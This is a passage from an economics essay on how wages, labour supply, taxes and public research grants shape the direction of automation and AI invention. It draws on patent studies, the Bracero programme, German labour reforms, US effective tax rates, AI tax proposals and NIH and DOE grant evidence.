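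The wages that matter to a machine maker are the ones its customers pay. Hémous and colleagues used the countries where each firm had patented machinery before 1995 to infer where its customers were, giving larger economies more weight. They then used these weights to average manufacturing labour costs across 41 countries. Two German machine makers, for example, face the same taxes and research subsidies at home, but if one sells mainly to the United States and the other to Italy, their customers' labour costs can change at different rates. The stricter versions of the analysis use only such differences between firms from the same country. The sample contains 3,236 firms, which produced just over half of the world's automation patents in machinery, counting only inventions that someone sought to patent in at least two countries. The study compares the firms' patents from 1997 to 2011 with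 wages two years earlier.

The elasticity of automation patents with respect to low-skill wages is between 2 and 5. The model is multiplicative, so a 10 per cent rise in these wages increases the expected number of automation patents by between 21 per cent (1.1² = 1.21) and 61 per cent (1.1⁵ = 1.61). The lower estimates (2.2 to 3.6) use the wages of all customers, and the higher ones (4.2 to 5.3) use only those of foreign customers. Each estimate is also imprecise. One of the middle ones, 2.6, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 4.8, which corresponds to between 4 and 59 per cent more patents for the same wage rise.

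Higher wages for high-skilled workers reduce automation patents by roughly as much as higher wages for low-skilled workers increase them. Factories need skilled people to program, operate and maintain automated machines, so the machines are less attractive when those people are expensive. Automation patenting therefore depends mostly on low-skill wages relative to high-skill wages. If both rise together, the two effects largely cancel out. In the simplest version of the analysis, a 10 per cent rise in both increases automation patents by only about 7 per cent.

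The best reason to think that wages cause the effect is that the same firms' other machinery patents, such as those for machines that use less energy or break down less often, did not respond in the same way. Of nine estimates of how low-skill wages affected these patents, only one was statistically significant, and only at the 10 per cent level. If customers were simply prospering and ordering more equipment, both kinds of patent should have risen.

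Hémous and colleagues also repeated their analysis using minimum wages in 22 countries instead of low-skill wages. The elasticity of automation inventions with respect to the minimum wage was about 2 when they counted all customers, but the estimate was less certain when they counted only foreign ones. This supports the worry that a minimum wage encourages engineers to invent replacements for the workers it protects.

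### When workers became cheaper

Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 deregulated temporary work, cut long-term unemployment benefits and reduced or removed social contributions on low-paid jobs. Low-skilled labour then became cheaper relative to high-skilled labour. Hémous and colleagues studied machine makers outside Germany, which the reforms should have affected mainly through their German customers. Until 2004, firms that relied more on the German market had been slightly increasing their automation patents relative to other firms, but this trend reversed after 2005. By 2010, automation patents had grown 27 per cent less at a firm with a tenth of its market in Germany than at a firm with no German market.

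Hémous and colleagues consider this consistent with their main results. Low-skill pay in Germany fell by 12.3 per cent relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world, and an elasticity of 2.5 implies a 31 per cent fall in automation patents. But that calculation applies to a firm that sells only in Germany. For a firm with a tenth of its market there, the same elasticity implies a fall of only about 3 per cent. The German case supports the direction of the effect, but the measured response is far too large to confirm its size. The reforms also made vacancies easier to fill, which measured pay does not capture, and the financial crisis came in the middle of the period.

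A different German policy provides a cleaner test. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to Germany from Eastern Europe between 1990 and 2006, and most of those who worked took low-skilled jobs. From 1996, most West German states assigned new arrivals to places by quota, and anyone who left within three years lost welfare benefits. So the newcomers could not choose regions with plenty of factory jobs, as many had before. Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024), in *Labor supply and automation innovation*, compared 127 regions by how many newcomers they received relative to their existing low-skilled workforce.

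Where the low-skilled workforce grew by 10 per cent, automation's share of local patents fell by about 3.3 percentage points, roughly an eighth of the 27 per cent average. The number of other patents hardly changed. Most of the effect came from large manufacturers, and from patents on production methods rather than on products for sale. Firms seem to have developed less automation for their own factories because they could hire people instead. Danzer and colleagues find that the effect worked through employment more than wages, which German labour market rules kept fairly rigid.

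They also find the effect only in regions where labour was scarce. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, automation makes labour cheaper, which slows further automation. The German results are evidence that such a correction exists. But if AI displaced so many people that labour was no longer scarce, a further increase in available workers might do little to slow automation.

### When workers became scarce

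The Bracero programme began in 1942 and brought Mexican workers to American farms under temporary contracts. The government let it expire at the end of 1964. By that year, Bracero workers made up about 11 per cent of seasonal farm labour, but foreign workers' share varied by crop, from 55 per cent in lettuce to 2 per cent in tobacco. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, used these differences to study how the programme's end affected invention. He searched harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 for the names of 16 crops and assigned each patent to the first crop it mentioned.

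For each additional percentage point of a crop's labour that had been foreign, annual patents after 1964 were 3.3 per cent higher. The effect was 2.3 per cent when San gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited. The average crop had about four harvesting patents a year before the programme ended. A crop that had relied on foreign workers by one standard deviation more (about 16 percentage points) gained nearly three more a year.

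The type of work also mattered. Harvesting took about half of the labour hours in growing a crop, and harvesting patents rose by 3.1 per cent for each percentage point of foreign labour. Cultivating took about a quarter of the hours, and its patents rose by 0.9 per cent. San found no clear effect for working the soil, which took even fewer hours. He treats this pattern as a sign that the new inventions were mainly labour-saving, since inventors have more to gain from saving labour in tasks that use a lot of it. He could not read this directly from the patents. One patent for a mechanical grape harvester, for example, contains no mention of labour, work or jobs.

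The government ended the Bracero programme in order to improve conditions for domestic farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), whose work San discusses, found that ending it raised neither their wages nor their employment. San's results suggest this was partly because new machines did some of the work that the missing labourers had done. Farm owners also lost, as land values fell in counties that had relied more on Bracero workers and stayed lower despite the new machines. San notes that people outside farming may have gained, for instance from cheaper food. But restricting the supply of labour seems not to have made farm workers more valuable.

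*Demographics and Automation*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), studies a labour shortage that develops slowly. Younger and middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, so an ageing country runs short of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55. To make sure that jobs and migration were not causing the result, they predicted this ratio from birth rates between 1950 and 1984. Between 1990 and 2025, Germany's ratio rises by about 20 percentage points more than America's. A difference of this size is associated with a 24 per cent higher ratio of robotics patents to all patents, which is about half of the actual gap between the two countries.

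The patent result is somewhat fragile. When Acemoglu and Restrepo control for the size of manufacturing and the total number of patents, the estimate across all 69 countries falls by more than a third and is no longer statistically significant, though it holds among richer countries. Ageing countries also export more robots, and more than 80 per cent of the robots installed worldwide in 2017 came from Germany and Japan. A shortage of workers in one country can therefore lead to machines that replace workers in another. A government that changes wages at home has only limited influence over what foreign inventors offer its employers.

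However, Danzer and colleagues cite a study by Doran and Yoon (2020) which found that an inflow of low-skilled workers during mass immigration to the United States in the early twentieth century increased the overall rate of invention. This need not contradict the other results, because the market size effect can raise invention overall even while plentiful labour makes automation less attractive.

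### Fuel and cotton

Energy economists found similar responses to prices before labour economists did. San cites two of the main studies, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) and Popp (2002), as showing that higher energy prices redirect invention towards energy-efficient technology. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and co-authors (2016) then found that car firms patented more clean technology and less dirty technology when fuel prices rose. They inferred each firm's markets from its patents, a method Hémous and colleagues later adapted. Hémous and colleagues put the fuel-price elasticities between 0.5 and 3 in absolute value, slightly smaller than their own for wages.

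They also point out that the car study does not separate foreign price changes from everything else happening in a firm's home country. If a government raised fuel taxes and subsidised electric car research at the same time, some of the subsidy's effect could be mistaken for an effect of the price. Their own wage estimates did not shrink when they made this separation, which is mildly reassuring about the method but doesn't show that the same would be true for fuel.

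A fuel tax encourages inventors to economise on fuel, which is what its supporters want. The equivalent for human judgment would be a tax on whatever competes with it, because making judgment more expensive would encourage inventors to economise on judgment.

Scarcity can also push invention towards the input that remains plentiful. During the American Civil War, British cotton mills lost much of their American supply and turned to Indian cotton, which needed different machinery. Hanlon (2015) found a burst of new technology suited to Indian cotton. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, these inventions more than reversed the initial rise in the price of American cotton relative to Indian. Indian cotton became more plentiful and eventually also relatively more valuable, because inventors had made it more useful. The theory allows the same outcome for experts if enough new tools are developed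 for a growing profession. However, the mills could substitute one kind of cotton for the other fairly easily, and employers may not be able to do the same with experts and novices.

### How fast inventors respond, and for how long

In the studies of wages, fuel and energy prices, the effect on patents typically peaks after two or three years. Harvesting patents rose soon after the Bracero programme ended and peaked three or four years later. San suspects that some of these inventions were nearly ready and needed only a little more incentive. When a policy makes a group of workers more expensive, machines that do their work may therefore begin to appear soon afterwards.

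The responses differ more in how long they last. The extra harvesting patents continued for at least 15 years. In the German regions that received more workers, the fall in automation was greatest in the fourth year and then faded to nothing. The effect of the Hartz reforms also weakened after 2010, though the recession may have caused this. The difference may be because the farms lost their workers permanently, while the German regions absorbed a single wave of arrivals, but none of the studies tests this.

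Path dependence would make a response last longer. Hémous and colleagues find evidence for it between firms but not within them. Firms whose inventors worked in countries with a large stock of automation knowledge produced more automation patents, but a firm's own past automation patents predicted slightly fewer in future. The researchers also simulated the years 1995 to 2009 with high-skilled workers 10 per cent cheaper relative to low-skilled ones. Automation's share of machinery patents rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and more than half of the increase came from firms building on accumulated knowledge. The simulation leaves out any effect of the new machines on wages, and such an effect could weaken the response.

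These results, like Acemoglu's estimates for cars, suggest that a temporary policy could have effects for years after it ends, but they give little reason to expect permanent effects.

### Do these results apply to AI?

Almost all of this evidence concerns machines that do physical work. Hémous and colleagues left out software unless it was part of a machinery patent, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing did not lead to more patents in computers or software. Danzer and colleagues counted computer programs as automation if they could run without continuing human intervention, but most of the effect they found came from manufacturing.

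The machinery estimates can mislead when applied to professional work. In the machinery data, a 10 per cent rise in high-skill wages goes with about 14 to 35 per cent fewer automation patents, but that estimate reflects the skilled people who keep factory machines running, and some AI would replace skilled professionals. Higher pay for radiologists should make a program that reads scans without them more attractive. It could make a program that needs a radiologist to interpret its output less attractive, because that program, like the factory machine, depends on skilled workers. Expensive professionals might therefore encourage inventors to build AI that replaces them and discourage AI that assists them, which is the opposite of what a policy to support human judgment is for.

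This prediction comes from the theory and cannot be tested with the machinery data. Hémous and colleagues end by asking how much of the recent technology for automating high-skill work, including AI, results from rising high-skill wages. Until someone estimates that share, the range of 2 to 5 is a poor guide to how AI developers would respond to a change in professional pay.

Farm machines are also more specialised than general-purpose AI models. San could compare lettuce with tobacco because a lettuce harvester is little use for tobacco. A general-purpose model can serve radiologists, accountants and mechanics, so the pay of any one profession probably has little effect on whether a company builds it. Wages seem more likely to affect the products that developers build on the model, such as a tool for reading scans.

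Low-skill wages may affect AI indirectly, through robots. In *Automation-Induced Innovation Shift*, Cong, Lu and colleagues (2025) find that firms with high exposure to robots shift their inventive work towards AI. Automated production generates data that AI research can use, and the shift is stronger in firms that generate more of it. If higher factory wages lead to more robots, and robots lead to more AI, a policy aimed at factory pay could eventually change the technology available for other work. This is only a possibility, because Cong and colleagues did not study wages.

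Chen and Wang (2024) come closer to addressing what makes different kinds of AI profitable. *Displacement or Augmentation?*, presented at the American Economic Association's 2025 meeting, covers more than 140,000 AI inventions in American patents from 2007 to 2023. Chen and Wang used language models to sort the patents into seven overlapping functions, including perception, decision-making and creativity. They then tracked hiring and departures at the firms that owned the patents, in the occupations most exposed to each function. Because growing firms may both patent more and hire more, they used the patent office's more or less random assignment of applications to examiners. Some examiners are more lenient than others, so whether a firm gets its patent is partly luck.

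AI for engaging with people, learning and creativity increased employment in the occupations exposed to it, while AI for perception reduced employment. Chen and Wang call the first group augmenting and the second displacing. They also class AI for language and decision-making as augmenting, although it did not bring in more people with skills new to the occupation. Patents for both kinds of AI raised the market value of the firms that owned them. Augmenting patents also raised productivity, while displacing patents reduced operating and wage costs.

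The value of a patent also depended on the labour market. Augmenting patents were worth more to firms that could recruit easily, and displacing patents were worth more where dismissing people cost less, for example in states with lower unemployment insurance coverage. If inventors follow expected profit, making people easier to hire and more expensive to dismiss should favour augmenting AI. But Chen and Wang measured the value of patents to their owners, and did not test whether labour market conditions changed what firms chose to invent. Higher dismissal costs could also make employers reluctant to hire, which would reduce the value of augmenting AI too.

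Their labels also depend on the number of people employed, which can rise while pay falls, as it did for the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's study. The labels reflect employment only at the firm that owns the patent. A company that sells image-generating software might hire more designers to improve it, and its patents would then count as augmenting even if its customers needed far fewer designers.

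## Taxes on automation and on labour

Taxes on wages and company profits already affect whether employers hire people or buy machines, even if governments don't intend them to. Governments can alter the relative price of labour and software by changing those taxes, but this affects invention only indirectly, through the employers who might buy what inventors produce.

### From a tax to an invention

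Suppose the American government cuts the payroll tax, hoping that fewer developers will work on the Aviation Maintenance Automator. For this to work, the cut must first lower airlines' cost of employing mechanics. If mechanics' take-home pay rises by the full amount of the cut, they gain, but the Automator is as attractive to airlines as before. The lower cost must then change what airlines buy. If employing a mechanic becomes 4 per cent cheaper but the Automator does the same work for a quarter of the price, the mechanic still loses the job.

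The developer then has to expect lower sales for long enough to change its plans. It has little reason to change them if Congress might soon reverse the cut, or if the cut affects only a tenth of its customers. The developer also needs something better to work on. It might switch to the AMT Assistant, but it might also try to make the Automator cheaper or leave aviation.

A tax on software works through the same steps, except that the developer may absorb some of it by lowering its price.

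### How heavily America taxes people and machines

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated effective tax rates, which combine all the taxes on using a little more labour or capital. For labour, they added the 15.3 per cent payroll tax to an average income tax of about 10 per cent for people outside the top 5 per cent of earners. They also adjusted for benefits such as health insurance, which are untaxed but worth only about 65 cents on the dollar to workers. This gave a rate of 25.5 per cent, or 33.5 per cent when counting the public support that people lose when they find work.

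The effective tax rate on capital is the share of an investment's required return that goes to tax. If software has to earn 5 per cent a year after depreciation to leave investors with 4.5 per cent, the effective tax rate is 10 per cent. This includes corporate income tax and investors' taxes on dividends, interest and capital gains.

Much depends on how quickly a company can deduct the cost of an asset from its taxable profit. If shareholders finance the investment, the yearly return it has to earn, including enough to cover its loss of value, is

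m = (r + δ) × (1 − ατ)/(1 − τ),

where r is the return shareholders require, δ is the share of its value that the asset loses each year, τ is the corporate tax rate, and α is today's value of the deductions for each dollar spent. With a 21 per cent tax and deductions worth 90 cents on the dollar, the tax raises the required return by 2.7 per cent. If the company can deduct the whole cost immediately, which is called expensing, α is 1 and the corporate tax cancels out. A company that borrows the money can also deduct the interest, so the government may end up subsidising the purchase.

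By this method, the effective tax on equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. Under the corporate tax, expensing lets companies deduct the cost of software immediately, as they already do with wages. The gap between taxes on labour and on software comes mainly from payroll and income taxes on wages, which are much heavier than the taxes investors pay on the returns from software.

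Acemoglu and his co-authors then used a model to find the best tax rates that would raise the same revenue as the system of the 2010s. These were 18.22 per cent on labour and 26.65 per cent on capital. The reform would reverse the gap between the two rates because the model assumes that labour and capital respond about equally to taxes and that 15 per cent of pay is rent, which makes employment too low to begin with. Employment would rise by 4.02 per cent and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. The welfare gain would equal only 0.38 per cent of consumption, partly because machines are only slightly cheaper than people at the tasks that would return to people.

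The weakest assumption is probably how much the supply of capital shrinks when governments tax it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent fall in the share of returns that investors keep reduces the supply by 0.65 per cent. In a comment published with the paper, Eric Zwick cited an earlier study that estimated 6 to 14 per cent. Robert Hall also suggested that if the supply were infinitely responsive, the best capital tax would be around 10 per cent, which is the actual rate the paper found for the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the evidence does not support infinite responsiveness, but agreed that the true figure is very uncertain.

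Olivier Blanchard was disappointed that the paper had so little direct evidence of how relative taxes affect automation. Zwick cited mixed evidence from tax breaks that let American companies deduct equipment costs sooner. Employment stayed the same or rose in places that benefited more. Tuzel and Zhang (2019) found that companies buying more equipment because of the tax breaks employed more skilled people and fewer unskilled ones. So a heavier tax on equipment might protect routine jobs but hurt people whose skills the equipment complements.

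### The 2025 tax law

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently restored companies' ability to deduct the full cost of equipment and software immediately. Without the act, the share they could deduct immediately would have fallen from 40 per cent in 2025 to zero in 2027. The act also let companies deduct research costs immediately again, instead of over five years. The table shows the resulting changes in effective tax rates for corporations, as estimated in the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). A negative rate is a subsidy.

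| Investment | Effective tax rate before the act | Effective tax rate after the act | Change in the yearly cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | −2.5% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% | −1.7% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% | −1.7% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% | −2.5% |

The act widened the gap in favour of machines and software. It also made earlier cuts in personal income tax permanent, but these were already in force, so workers' tax rates changed little from 2025 law. The 1.8 per cent figure and the 25.5 per cent rate on labour come from studies that use different methods, so the difference between them does not measure the new gap. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the average rate across the economy is close to its level in 2018, just after the previous reform.

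The last column of the table gives a better idea of how much employers' behaviour might change. A dollar's worth of prepackaged software costs a company about 78 cents a year to use, mostly because software loses value quickly. Tax is a small part of that cost, so even a very large cut in the tax rate reduces it by less than 2 per cent.

Many employers pay for AI by subscription or by use, and can normally deduct the fees immediately, as they do wages. Expensing therefore matters more to the companies that build data centres and develop models. Ramzanali (2026) reports in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI paid no federal corporate income tax because they were not profitable, so an extra deduction was worth less to them in the short run.

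### What cheaper labour might do to invention

The employment estimate above treats adopting automation and inventing it as a single decision. Combining the tax model with the patent evidence gives a rough idea of the effect on invention alone. Cutting the effective tax on labour from 25.5 to 18.22 per cent would raise take-home pay by 9.8 per cent if employers' costs stayed the same. But the model's equations imply that take-home pay has to rise by only 5.8 per cent to bring in 4.02 per cent more labour, so employers' labour costs would fall by about 3.6 per cent.

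Using machinery patents, Hémous and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of automation inventions with respect to low-skill wages was between 2 and 5. At those elasticities, a 4 per cent fall in labour costs would reduce the number of automation inventions by between 8 per cent (0.96² ≈ 0.92) and 18 per cent (0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82).

Even for machinery, these figures are probably too high for a general tax cut. They assume that high-skill labour costs stay the same, but a general cut would lower those too. If both high-skill and low-skill labour costs fall by 4 per cent, the simplest version of the patent analysis implies only about 3 per cent fewer automation inventions. Foreign sales also weaken the effect. If the tax cut went only to low-skilled workers, a machine maker with half its market abroad would see its customers' average low-skill labour costs fall by 2 per cent, and would produce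 4 to 10 per cent fewer automation inventions.

For AI, the effect could be even smaller, or could reverse, because professionals who are cheaper to employ might encourage AI that needs them as well as discourage AI that replaces them. A 4 per cent saving makes no difference where AI is already far cheaper than a person. Where no system can do the task yet, developers may care far more about whether they can build one than about a few per cent of an accountant's pay.

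One advantage of a payroll tax cut is that it does not make assistive tools more expensive. If it led airlines to hire more technicians, the market for the AMT Assistant would grow.

### The robot tax debate

A government could instead raise the price of machines. Many economists object because robots are intermediate inputs, which companies use to produce other things. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government that can set its other taxes freely should not distort how companies produce. Suppose an airline can have a repair done by a technician for $50 or by a robot for $48. A 5 per cent tax raises the robot's price to $50.40, so the airline uses the technician. The government collects no robot tax on that repair, and the repair uses $2 more in resources than it would have without the tax.

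This objection assumes that wages reflect what a worker's time is worth elsewhere. If 15 per cent of the technician's pay is rent, meaning pay above that level, the real cost of the repair is $42.50, and using the technician saves society $5.50. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a government with the right taxes on labour and capital would have no reason to discourage automation. But they find that if Congress leaves those taxes as they were in the 2010s, an automation tax of 10.15 per cent would raise employment by 1.14 per cent and reduce output by only 0.1 per cent.

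Their automation tax is more selective than a robot tax because it applies only to machines in tasks where people still have a comparative advantage. In tasks that suit machines much better, making machines cheaper is often best because it helps people who do the remaining work.

Lawrence Katz, another commenter on the paper, doubted that a tax office could tell which tasks a machine affects, since even a narrow category such as software includes both products that help workers and ones that displace them. He also cited French evidence that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, where a tax might reduce employment. Zwick expected companies to relabel their investments. Faster deductions for equipment have already created a profession of consultants who reclassify parts of buildings to qualify for them. Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of an automation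 tax needed more thought.

Another argument for taxing robots is that automation increases inequality. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, model an economy in which automation keeps getting cheaper and people choose which skills to acquire. They find that a robot tax is optimal while today's routine workers, who can no longer move into other occupations, are still in the labour force. Once those workers retire, the optimal tax is zero. Earlier estimates suggest that temporary policies rarely change the direction of invention permanently, but this tax doesn't need to, because its purpose is to protect workers who can't change occupations.

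The best tax may also be small. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put it at between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, given current American income taxes, according to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?* Even at 3.7 per cent, the $48 robot repair would cost at most $49.78, and the airline would still choose the robot. Costinot and Werning also find in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that the best tax may fall as automation advances and inequality grows. These taxes don't depend on whether a person can understand or stop the machine, so they affect pay and jobs much more than they affect human control.

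### Taxes on AI itself

Recent American proposals would tax AI companies, the computing power they use or the output of their models. Many are intended mainly to raise money. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, as Ramzanali notes, so replacing workers on a large scale could cause a budget shortfall. Supporters also hope to change incentives. Bill Gates, who favours taxes on robots and AI tokens, says the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

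A House bill from Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would charge major AI companies either 2 per cent of the value of their tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services, whichever raises more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise when unemployment went above 5 per cent, and the money would fund new jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund bill would use taxes on AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*).

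The table covers the main kinds of proposal, including a training subsidy and the automation tax from the economic model.

| Proposal | What it applies to | Does it separate AI that assists people from AI that replaces them? |
|---|---|---|
| Token or AI revenue tax | AI companies' output or sales | No |
| Tax on chips or data centre electricity | Computing power | No |
| One-time levy paid in shares | Ownership of leading AI companies | No |
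| Layoff tax | Employers that dismiss workers | Partly, by its effect on jobs |
| Automation tax | Capital used in tasks that still suit people | Yes, if officials can identify the tasks |
| AI training credit | Employers' spending on training | Partly, because a company needs workers to train |

A token tax would raise the cost of the AMT Assistant and the Automator by the same percentage if both spent the same share of their costs on tokens. The tax could also make human judgment less valuable, because it would tax predictions, and in Agrawal and colleagues' model better predictions usually make judgment more valuable.

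At 2 per cent, the tax would also prevent very little harmful automation. In the earlier example of a worker paid $20 an hour, replacement was wasteful if the software cost between $17 and $20. Even if the developer passes on the whole tax, it changes the employer's decision only when the software costs more than $19.61 before tax. Preventing all the wasteful replacements would take a tax of nearly 18 per cent, which hospitals and airlines would also pay on tools that help their staff.

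Raising the tax rate as unemployment rises would give the AI industry a shared interest in keeping people employed, but would give any one developer very little incentive to help. A company that stopped selling AI that replaces workers would bear the whole cost, while its competitors would share the benefit of a lower tax. The tax would also rise in ordinary recessions, even if AI had displaced nobody.

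Taxes on computing power have similar problems. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists an excise tax on the energy used by data centres among the plans progressives have floated. Evidence on fuel prices suggests that such a tax would encourage developers to economise on electricity, which might produce a more efficient Automator. The tax would favour assistants over replacements only if assistants needed less computing, and an assistant that discusses every case with a technician might well need more.

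Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. This would spread the companies' profits more widely without changing the relative price of labour and software. If the public's shares carried enough votes, the government could push the companies towards different products, but that influence would come from ownership rather than from the tax.

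A layoff tax comes closer to distinguishing between assistance and replacement because it depends on what happens to workers. Chen and Wang's finding that patents for AI that displaces workers are worth more where dismissals are cheap suggests that such a tax could influence developers too. But it would also discourage hiring, and it would miss employers that stop replacing people who leave. It would also miss cases where workers keep their jobs but no longer use their judgment in them. An airline could give every mechanic the Automator, stop paying for their expertise and owe no tax because it had dismissed nobody.

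The training credit, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would cover 30 per cent of what companies spend on retraining workers in areas such as machine learning and prompt engineering, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Unlike a token tax, the credit would make it cheaper to combine AI with a trained worker than to use AI alone. Its effect on judgment would depend on whether the qualifying courses taught workers when to overrule an AI system or only how to follow its instructions.

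## Research grants and subsidies

A research grant pays researchers directly, whereas a tax influences inventors only through the employers who might buy their products. A government that wanted more tools like the AMT Assistant could pay a university to collect thousands of difficult repair cases and test which questions from the software help technicians find the fault. A company might not pay for this work, because its competitors could use the results too. The project would also train doctoral students, some of whom would later work for developers. Once the cases were public, a company building an assistant wouldn't need to collect its own, so a product that had been too expensive to develop might become profitable.

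A general research subsidy, such as a tax credit for all research spending, is meant to increase research of every kind, which firms do too little of because others benefit from much of what they learn. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, cites estimates that research returns about 60 per cent to society and 15 per cent to the firm that pays for it. It also cites evidence that a 10 per cent cut in the after-tax cost of research raises spending on it by at least 10 per cent in the long run. But a general subsidy gives the Automator's developer the same percentage as the Assistant's, so if the market already favours automation, the subsidy mostly pays for more automation. To change the direction of research, a government has to choose a subject to fund, and it may choose the wrong one.

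### From public research to private patents

Governments tend to fund subjects that already look promising, so it is hard to tell whether their money causes the inventions that follow. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem using the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. About 180 committees, each covering a branch of science, score the applications. The NIH's 27 institutes, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, then fund their applications in order of rank until the money runs out. Luck plays a large part close to the cut-off, so in some years more borderline applications in an area such as cell signalling in cancer succeed than expected. The paper compares private patenting after these windfalls with patenting in less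 lucky areas.

An extra $10 million in government funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one for every two or three grants. This figure already accounts for companies that cut back their own research because the government was paying for something similar.

Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. This hardly matters in medicine, where a cancer grant that leads to a heart drug is still a success. It matters more to a government trying to steer AI toward complementing human judgment, because a company could use the publicly funded repair cases to train a robot that replaces mechanics.

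Much of the influence of research grants is also indirect. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, summarises a study of 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4 per cent of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 31 per cent produced research that private companies' patents later cited.

The Second World War provides the best evidence that public research money can redirect invention permanently. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023), whose work Acemoglu and colleagues cite, found that the American government's wartime research contracts with companies and universities shifted American invention towards the funded technologies for good. The effect was more persistent than one would expect from Acemoglu's estimates of path dependence. But the wartime programme was exceptionally large, and the armed forces were waiting to use the results.

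### Small grants to new companies

The US Department of Energy runs competitions for small companies on narrow topics, such as solar-powered desalination. Officials rank the applicants before they know how many will win. On average, 11 companies compete for fewer than two awards. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared companies just above the cut-off with companies just below it, since the two groups should have been about equally good. Winning a first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital.

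Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*, studied more than 4,500 applicants between 1995 and 2013. A first grant of up to $150,000 increased a company's patents, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250 per cent. Winning a grant also increased the number of people a company employed by 19 per cent and the wages it paid by 11 per cent.

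Second grants of up to $1 million achieved much less per dollar. They doubled citation-weighted patents but had no clear effect on employment, revenue or wages. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of second grants, because too few companies applied for Howell to compare only those near the cut-off. The weaker results may partly reflect which companies applied. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40 per cent of first-round winners did not apply for a second grant, and finds signs that weaker companies were more likely to apply. First grants also did less for companies that had won before, with the effect on patents falling by about 20 per cent for each earlier award.

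If AI companies respond in the same way, a government that wants assistive tools should give many small grants to newcomers and be wary of funding companies that win grants regularly. But the effect on venture capital was smaller for software companies than for hardware companies. Howell also could not see what the companies' patents were about, so her results show that the grants increased invention but not that they changed its direction.

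### The price of changing subject

The NIH also runs targeted competitions, typically setting aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a topic such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these competitions to measure how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. It examines which scientists applied, how much money was on offer, and how similar the topic was to their earlier work.

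Scientists' decisions to apply for a grant depended far more on how close their work was to its topic than on the money offered. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose work was closest to the topic affected applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change subject by 30 per cent, which is a common size of change in the data. None of the NIH's common types of grant pays that much. Myers also compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good. The winners published more and moved closer to the topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

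Targeted grants can still be worth the money. The $4 million would pay for research as well as the change of subject, and Myers finds that targeted competitions may attract scientists productive enough to more than offset the extra cost.

In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compare targeted and general funding more directly. They matched scientists who had won energy grants with similar scientists who had not, and tracked both groups' publications. The winners' research moved towards the topic of the grant. The shift was largest at ARPA-E, an American energy research agency that seeks out scientists from other fields, and smaller under the National Science Foundation's general calls for proposals. Matching cannot fully rule out that some ARPA-E applicants were already planning to change field.

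A government can also train new scientists for a field instead of moving established ones into it. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary estimates of the cost. Congress often gives the Department of Energy more or less for a technology than the department requested, sometimes because of a powerful politician's local interests. Dugoua and her co-authors predicted each technology's funding from the department's request and the party in power, and treated the difference between actual and predicted funding as luck. A 10 per cent increase in a technology's accumulated funding raised the number of doctoral dissertations on it by about 2 to 4 per cent. Each extra dissertation cost $3 million to $6 million.

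That is close to Myers's price for moving one biomedical scientist part of the way toward a new research topic, but a new graduate may stay in the field for a whole career. Training also increases the number of qualified researchers. If their number is limited, grants to companies may bid up their pay without producing much more research.

Companies hired close to 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004, according to figures that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. A graduate who learned to design assistive tools on a public grant might then build them for a large developer, which would be a success for the policy, or might take a better-paid job working on the Automator.

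### Money that lasts

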